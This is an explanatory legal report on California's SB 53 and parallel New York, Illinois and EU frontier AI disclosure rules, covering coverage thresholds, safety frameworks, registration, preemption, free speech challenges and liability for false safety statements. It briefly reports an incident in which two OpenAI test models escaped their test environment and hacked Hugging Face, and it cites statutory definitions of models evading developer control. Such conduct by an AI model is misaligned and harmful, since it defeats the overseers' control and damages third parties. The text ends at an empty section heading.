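# Legal liability and compliance risk in publishing frontier AI safety disclosures

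## What frontier AI disclosure laws require

Frontier AI disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report some dangers to a government. California enacted the first such state law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. DLA Piper's client alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the date its duties began. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which John Bailey compares with California's in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. The European Union has its own rules for such models.

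California's law covers much of the industry because 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state, according to Fortune (2025). It also creates an unusual legal risk, because most of what a developer must publish describes its own practices in its own words, and anyone can later compare that description with what the company did. Disputes over what AI companies tell the public have already reached the courts. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

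California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its main rules in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code and its rules on employees in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

### Which models and companies the law covers

Section 22757.11 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations in total. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many.

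Later training counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model qualifies as a frontier model.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power, so the law can apply to a company months before it has anything to release. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any business that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI. A laboratory with $40 million in sales counts as large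 if its parent company takes in $2 billion.

Trade groups objected to the revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers dated two days before the final Senate vote, reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. Citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they argued that small firms can build models just as dangerous as those of big ones. They could also quote a caution against such tests from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which Newsom had commissioned. The Legislature partly conceded the point. It said in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department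 of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions (section 22757.14), though only the Legislature can change them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 is narrow in subject. Biased hiring decisions, copyright infringement and bad medical advice all fall outside it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

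- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk meets the definition only if it involves both the scale of harm and the kind of conduct the law describes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of conduct as alternatives to the casualty and damage figures, which would make the law far broader than it is. A risk that a model acting unsupervised will steal $1.2 billion in one attack meets the definition, but a risk of eight unrelated thefts of $150 million each does not, even though the total is the same. A $5 billion fall in a company's share value does not count either, because section 22757.16 excludes lost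 equity value.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could already find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

### The duties

The central duty falls on large frontier developers alone. Under section 22757.12(a), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework"). In it the company has to describe how it approaches ten subjects:

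1. building national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices, into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards that lower the risk, in light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
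5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes;
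10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A threshold under the second heading might be the point at which a model could give a novice real help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

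Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report (section 22757.12(c)). Deploying means making the model available to others for use, but does not include giving outside testers access mainly so that they can evaluate it. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many of them already issued with new models.

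Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

California requires two kinds of filing with its Office of Emergency Services, both exempt from the state's public records law. Large frontier developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained this duty by noting that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when no transparency report exists. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, ordinarily within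 15 days of discovery (section 22757.13).

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who raise certain concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting these concerns.

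Section 22757.12(e) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15, large frontier developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The act also imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no fine for violating them.

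### Who chooses the safety measures

The company must describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects, but the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. The words "comply with" make the company's choices binding. Once it has published its measures, it must follow them and describe them honestly.

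On outside testing, the fifth subject, one company might write that independent experts will test every frontier model before release, while another writes that it will bring in independent experts when its own staff judge that they would help. Both have described an approach. If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, the first company has broken its framework, and therefore the law, but the second probably has not. The stricter promise carries more legal risk, which gives companies an incentive to promise less.

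Defenders think the trade is worth making. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic supported the bill, writing to lawmakers that without it, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. On that view, the law helps more by making existing measures harder to drop than by adding new ones.

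The main objection to these laws is that a company's disclosures are only as reliable as the checks on them. Bommasani and colleagues drew this lesson from the tobacco industry, where manufacturers confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them. They concluded that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. A year later, California returned to the idea with two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognized system of AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).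 Under SB 53 itself, much of the checking depends on employees who come forward and on an attorney general who may hear of a breach only after something has gone wrong.

### From voluntary policies to a statute

Developers were writing safety frameworks before any state required them. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar documents. In its findings, the Legislature described these frameworks as an established industry best practice, but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

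The first attempt to legislate, SB 1047, went much further. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to cover models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offense and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first offense and $60 million for each later one.

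OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the rules were not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He accepted that the state needed safety protocols and should not wait for a catastrophe. He then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert group. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the group's report, which appeared in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published safety information, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

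By then SB 53 was already in the legislature as a smaller bill. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025, in a version that Inside Global Tech (2025) described as a whistleblower bill. On July 9, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill based on the experts' recommendations. Further amendments in early September narrowed it. Besides dropping the audits, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the employee protections, and took risk assessments of internal use out of public view. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The final law kept the 10^26 threshold from SB 1047, so it still singles out the largest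 models, which was one of Newsom's complaints about the earlier bill, but it requires less of their developers.

The narrowing mattered in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), and Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had disclosed the hack itself, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

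### Why the general counsel's job changes

A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer, who advises its executives and directors, oversees its legal compliance and manages its lawsuits. While safety policies were voluntary, a general counsel had reason to care whether they misled anyone, but researchers and managers were largely responsible for following them. Writing about whistleblowers, Bommasani and colleagues noted that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy "may not violate any existing laws".

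SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. Suppose a framework commits the company to repeat its biological weapons tests whenever it substantially retrains a model. A product team that is short of time skips the tests for such an update and relies on the old results, and the model turns out to be harmless. This would have been an embarrassment in 2024, but it is now a failure to comply with the framework, and section 22757.15 lets the attorney general seek a penalty without showing that anyone was harmed or deceived. A staff risk assessor who reports the shortcut to the attorney general has legal protection. If the company makes a material change to the testing commitment, it must publish the change and justify it.

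Before a release, the general counsel needs to know in some technical detail what the research and product teams are doing. A company that complies with SB 53 can still be liable under other laws, because section 5(c) of the act leaves every duty and remedy under those laws in place. But Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers with sound practices would face less litigation over safety if those practices were public and independently verified. SB 53 requires publication but not verification, so a general counsel who wants that protection has to arrange for outside checks.

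## Working out which laws apply and whether they will last

A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used to train its model, how much revenue its corporate group earned, which company in the group did the training, and where people can use the model. A general counsel should recheck these facts whenever the company plans a large training run, buys another business or enters a new market. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), advises companies still below the thresholds to track their growth too, because the duties begin when a company crosses them.

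### Counting training compute

The three state laws share a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the one in the European Union's AI Act. The act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

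New York and Illinois, like California, count later training toward the compute total. None of the three sets a method for estimating that total or mentions failed runs or synthetic data (training material that another model generated). Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, does count synthetic data, so a company may need one total for the states and another for the EU.

It is less clear whether the laws cover a company that builds on another company's model. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train and uses another 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, which passes the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and this company has used about a tenth of it. The company has a good argument that it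 is not a frontier developer, but a court could disagree because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider, the EU term for the responsible developer, if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power. A third of 9.8 × 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^25, so the company in the example stays below the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for companies that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the same company would exceed. It would then owe every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's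 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Counting revenue and naming the developer

The state laws' $500 million revenue test uses calendar years, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to recalculate its revenue. The laws do not define the "control" that makes two businesses affiliates, so it may be unclear whether an investor with, for example, 45 percent of the shares is one. They also do not specify whether sales between affiliates count.

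Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original defined a large developer by computing power and the amendment replaced that with California's revenue threshold. Summaries from before the amendment are unreliable on this definition. The EU has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, so those duties can apply to a start-up with almost no sales.

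The state duties fall on the "person" that trained the model. In a corporate group, one company may employ the researchers, another may own the model weights and a third may sell access. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group acting in concert, which makes it hard to escape the law by dividing a training run among subsidiaries. California's act has no such definition. The general counsel should name the same company in every framework and filing. That company must comply with the framework, so the general counsel should also check that it has authority over the staff who run the safety tests.

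### Finding where the model is offered

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Having one office there where engineers work on the model, or one group of customers there, is probably enough. Latham & Watkins reads the Illinois law as having a similar geographic limit. The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

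SB 53 has no clause of this kind. A developer in Texas could argue that California cannot regulate work done entirely elsewhere. That argument becomes much weaker once Californians can use the model, and few frontier developers would want to withhold their models from the state.

The EU rules apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and the provider can remain responsible after licensing the model to another company. For example, an American developer that supplies a model to a German software company to build into a product keeps a model provider's duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

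### A company near both thresholds

Alder is a hypothetical private company in San Francisco that sells access to its model across the United States and the EU. Its engineers can estimate training compute in two ways.

The usual formula multiplies the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Alder's model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The other method uses hardware figures. Alder ran 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second but achieved 40 percent of that, which gives a total of 6.9 × 10^25 operations.

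| | Formula | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Planned fine-tuning for coding | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.02 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^25 |

The formula puts Alder over the 10^26 threshold, but the hardware estimate puts it under, and the state laws do not settle which method is right. Alder should choose a method before it knows the result, write down why, and treat a total this close to the threshold as over it. If it wants to stay outside the laws, it can cancel the coding run, which would bring both totals below the threshold.

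Alder's revenue is just as close to the threshold. In 2026 Alder earned $310 million, its subsidiary earned $120 million, and another company under the same controlling owner earned $90 million. The total is $520 million, or $490 million without the $30 million in sales among the three. The higher figure better fits the term "gross revenues," so Alder should assume that it qualifies as large.

Alder approves the coding run on November 3, 2026. On the cautious count, it becomes a frontier developer in California that day, because it has started training a model and intends to exceed 10^26 operations. Because its 2025 revenue was $280 million, a model it releases in December needs only the basic transparency report. On January 1, 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer. California gives it no grace period, so Alder's safety framework must be ready that day, when New York's law also takes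 effect.

Alder's European duties began much earlier. The original run alone was seven times the EU threshold. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the notification may be due before training is complete. Alder knew the size of the run when planning it, so it should have notified the Commission close to the start of the run.

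### The four regimes compared

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 7, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as built on the same core template. The EU combines binding duties in the AI Act with a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet those duties.

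| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, if the model has a link to New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties above 10^25 operations or after designation |
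| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework "in detail"; transparency reports | Transparency reports with machine-readable summaries; from 2028, safety framework and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What they file confidentially | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California | Full safety framework; model reports; serious incident reports |
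| Other filings | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year | Notification of a model with systemic risk |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; state AI office for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| From when | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

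The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and yearly audit requirements until 2028, but not those for transparency reports, incident reports or summaries of internal-use assessments. A company should not assume it will have no obligations in Illinois in 2027.

The EU also has a transition period. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission can already act on newer models. It can evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from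 the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Registering in New York

Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York. Developers file the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. He will oversee the law's rollout as deputy director.

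Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the state would start requiring registration in November 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) says disclosure statements are required from January 1, 2027, which matches the statute. A company that has not filed by the end of December needlessly risks a penalty for each day without a statement.

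The form requires a company to give its business names, its New York addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. A public company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. If Alder sells 7 percent of its shares to a new investor in March 2027, it should expect to file again.

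New York's public records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use risk assessments but does not mention disclosure statements, so a private company should not promise its investors that their names will stay secret. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so competitors and journalists can see which have not.

DIGIT can add duties without a new law. Section 1429 lets it write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. Large developers each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs.

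### Where one document can serve several laws

A single safety framework can satisfy all three states if it is written to New York's standard. The states require the framework to cover the same ten subjects, but New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them, while California and Illinois require a description of how it approaches them. However, every detail added for New York also becomes binding in the other two states. If a company skips a test that its framework promised, it may have to answer to the attorneys general of all three states.

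One system card can also serve as the transparency report in all three states if the company adds a machine-readable version of its risk summaries for Illinois. The company can send all three governments the same quarterly summary of its internal-use assessments. Quarterly filing is the simplest choice because the company needs approval from New York and Illinois, though not California, to use any other schedule. Incident reports need more care because the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

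EU requirements make it harder to use one document for every jurisdiction. Under the code of practice, a provider's framework must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The state laws require only a description of internal governance. The code also covers harmful manipulation of people, a risk outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a company publishes one framework containing all of this, its European commitments become enforceable in California, including those on subjects that California law does not require it to address.

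A company can avoid this by publishing a common core and sending the AI Office a confidential supplement. The supplement has to agree with the public text, because a weaker safeguard in the supplement could become evidence that the published version was misleading.

Providers do not have to follow the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they can show compliance by "alternative adequate means". This option is open to Meta, which refused to sign. A company that uses it can draft more freely but has to persuade the AI Office that its approach is good enough.

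### Whether Washington can displace the state laws

The federal government can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. But preemption requires Congress to pass a statute or an agency to act under one, so a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The task force must still persuade a court to block those laws. It could argue that they burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law that affected pig farmers across the country.

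Trump signed another order in June 2026, which set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Because the review is voluntary, there is little in it for a state law to conflict with. It could matter more if it became mandatory, because all three states can accept federal rules in place of their own. California and New York would accept them only for incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly allowed a federal standard to substitute for the whole act, as long as the standard also includes independent audits.

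The White House's best argument is that differing state laws raise costs and are unfair to voters in other states. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". State officials answer that someone has to act while Congress does not, and Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

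The argument that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak against the present frontier laws. New York amended its act to match California's, Illinois copied both, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need only modest adjustments. Illinois's audits and the different registration rules support the argument somewhat, and every new state bill will strengthen it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework for AI. For three years after enactment, it would also block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), no one has formally introduced it.

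If Congress passed the draft on July 1, 2027, the block would last until July 1, 2030, and state laws could then come back into force. Its scope would depend on the final wording. A duty to test a model during training clearly concerns development, but a duty to publish a report when the model goes on sale may not. General laws against deceiving consumers do not specifically regulate AI, so a company would probably still be liable for a false safety claim.

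### The free speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a developer could argue that a state cannot force it to publish its views on whether its product might kill people.

The closest support for a First Amendment challenge to AI disclosure laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in September 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express opinions on controversial political subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

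SB 53 resembles that law. Deciding which capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" takes judgment, and experts disagree sharply about it. A developer that thinks such fears are exaggerated must still publish a document organized around them.

California's best defense against a First Amendment challenge is that SB 53 concerns a company's own product and what the company does to make it safe. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given states more room to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about commercial services. Whether a company tested a model for help with biological weapons, and what the test found, are facts. SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds, so they need not adopt the state's view of what is dangerous. California seems to have the stronger argument on transparency reports, but its argument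 is less secure for the parts of a framework that call for predictions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested a related argument. In December 2025 it sued to stop AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary ruling, but it suggests that courts will not treat every AI disclosure rule like the one in *X Corp.* The trade secret argument would be weaker still against SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets.

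Even a successful challenge might leave most of a company's obligations in place. SB 53 is severable, so incident reporting could survive a ruling against the framework requirement. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so their courts would not have to follow its decision.

### Bills that would add duties

California is considering many more state laws while some in Washington are trying to limit them. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session, California lawmakers introduced two major bills, both backed by state Attorney General Rob Bonta.

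AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before releasing a model or using it internally. One such threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

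SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would make developers publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers. Regulators could also limit the computing power that goes into frontier research and require a minimum share for safety.

These bills would change the basic approach of SB 53, under which a company chooses its own safety measures and the state holds it to them. Supporters think time is short, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, wrote that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Industry is divided. WilmerHale noted that leading AI executives met Trump in September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in December that governments will need to define safe limits in law in 2027.

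Neither bill is law, and both may change a good deal. California's constitution normally prevents committees from acting on a bill for 30 days, so the first hearings cannot come before January. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. Lawmakers can make a bill take effect immediately only by a two-thirds vote.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Hochul has said New York may look at a similar "kill switch" requirement.

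### What a company risks by waiting

One reason to build a compliance program for laws that Congress could suspend within a year is that both laws will already be in force when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. New York's takes effect two days earlier, and California's will have been in force for a year. A company that waits for the new Congress will already have broken the law, and a later federal statute would not necessarily excuse earlier violations.

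Waiting also saves less than it seems to. Congress cannot remove the EU's duties, so a developer that sells in Europe has to assess and manage systemic risks whatever happens to SB 53. The work that only the states require is mostly registration, quarterly filings and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. It makes sense to spend little on that work and to use short contracts that the company can end if the law changes.

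A company that rushes to publish an ambitious framework to impress regulators also takes a risk, because its promises may outlast the statute that required them. If Congress blocked SB 53, the company could stop following its framework without breaching that act. But if the company left the framework on its website, customers could still read it as a description of its practices, and general consumer protection law would still apply to it.

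## What makes a published safety statement unlawful

A false safety statement can violate SB 53, state laws against deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission Act. SB 53 makes an exception for honest errors that were reasonable at the time, but California's general consumer law may not, so a general counsel has to check each statement against more than one standard.

A misstatement can break these laws even if the model never hurts anyone. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can commit a violation by misdescribing how it tested a harmless model. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Senator Wiener ended one message about the July 2025 amendments with the words "No liability." He was referring to liability for harm that a model causes, and a developer does not violate SB 53 merely because its model contributes to a disaster.

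### What SB 53 prohibits

The first part of the ban in section 22757.12(e) covers statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk. The second part covers statements by a large frontier developer about following its own framework.

The act does not define "statement" or limit the word to the framework and the transparency report, so it probably covers blog posts, sales presentations, interviews, testimony and confidential filings with the state. The statement must be the developer's own. A company is ordinarily responsible for what its executives and spokespeople say on its behalf. An engineer who boasts about the company's safeguards on a personal account probably does not speak for the company, unless it shares the post.

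The first part of the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's own models and about how the developer manages that risk. If a developer falsely claims that its model answers 97 percent of medical questions correctly, SB 53 does not apply, because wrong medical answers are not a catastrophic risk. Nor does the ban cover a false claim about a competitor's model. It probably does cover a false account of how the company protects its model weights, since the act treats the security of unreleased weights as part of managing catastrophic risk.

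The second part covers both claims of compliance, such as "we followed our framework for this release," and denials of violations. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with a new model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Any company's reply to such an accusation is a statement about its compliance, so a false denial would be a second violation. Press officers who respond quickly to reporters may not realize this.

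A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold is not required to have a framework, and the second part of the ban does not apply to it. If it voluntarily publishes a framework and falsely claims to follow it, the claim could still violate the first part, which covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### How much an error has to matter

A false detail violates the ban only if it is material, and SB 53 doesn't define that word either. A court would probably borrow a definition from related law. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labeled as made in the United States, the California Supreme Court said that a misrepresentation is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. Securities law has a similar test based on a reasonable investor. SB 53 has a wider audience, since the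 California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The reasonable reader might therefore be a state official deciding whether to investigate, or a hospital deciding whether to install the model.

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards blocked 98 percent of 5,000 dangerous requests, when the true figure was 96 percent. Then 200 requests got through, twice the 100 implied by the report. If the company's framework requires a score of at least 97 percent before release, the error conceals that the safeguards failed the test and is almost certainly material. If the framework sets no minimum and the company's previous model scored 80 percent, the company can argue more plausibly that the difference would not have changed anyone's decision.

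Trade groups seeking changes to the bill complained that it could punish good-faith developers for a "possible paperwork error." In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the Legislature did not grant this. The materiality requirement addresses part of the complaint, but it applies only to statements, so a company that misses a filing deadline cannot rely on it.

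### The exception for honest and reasonable statements

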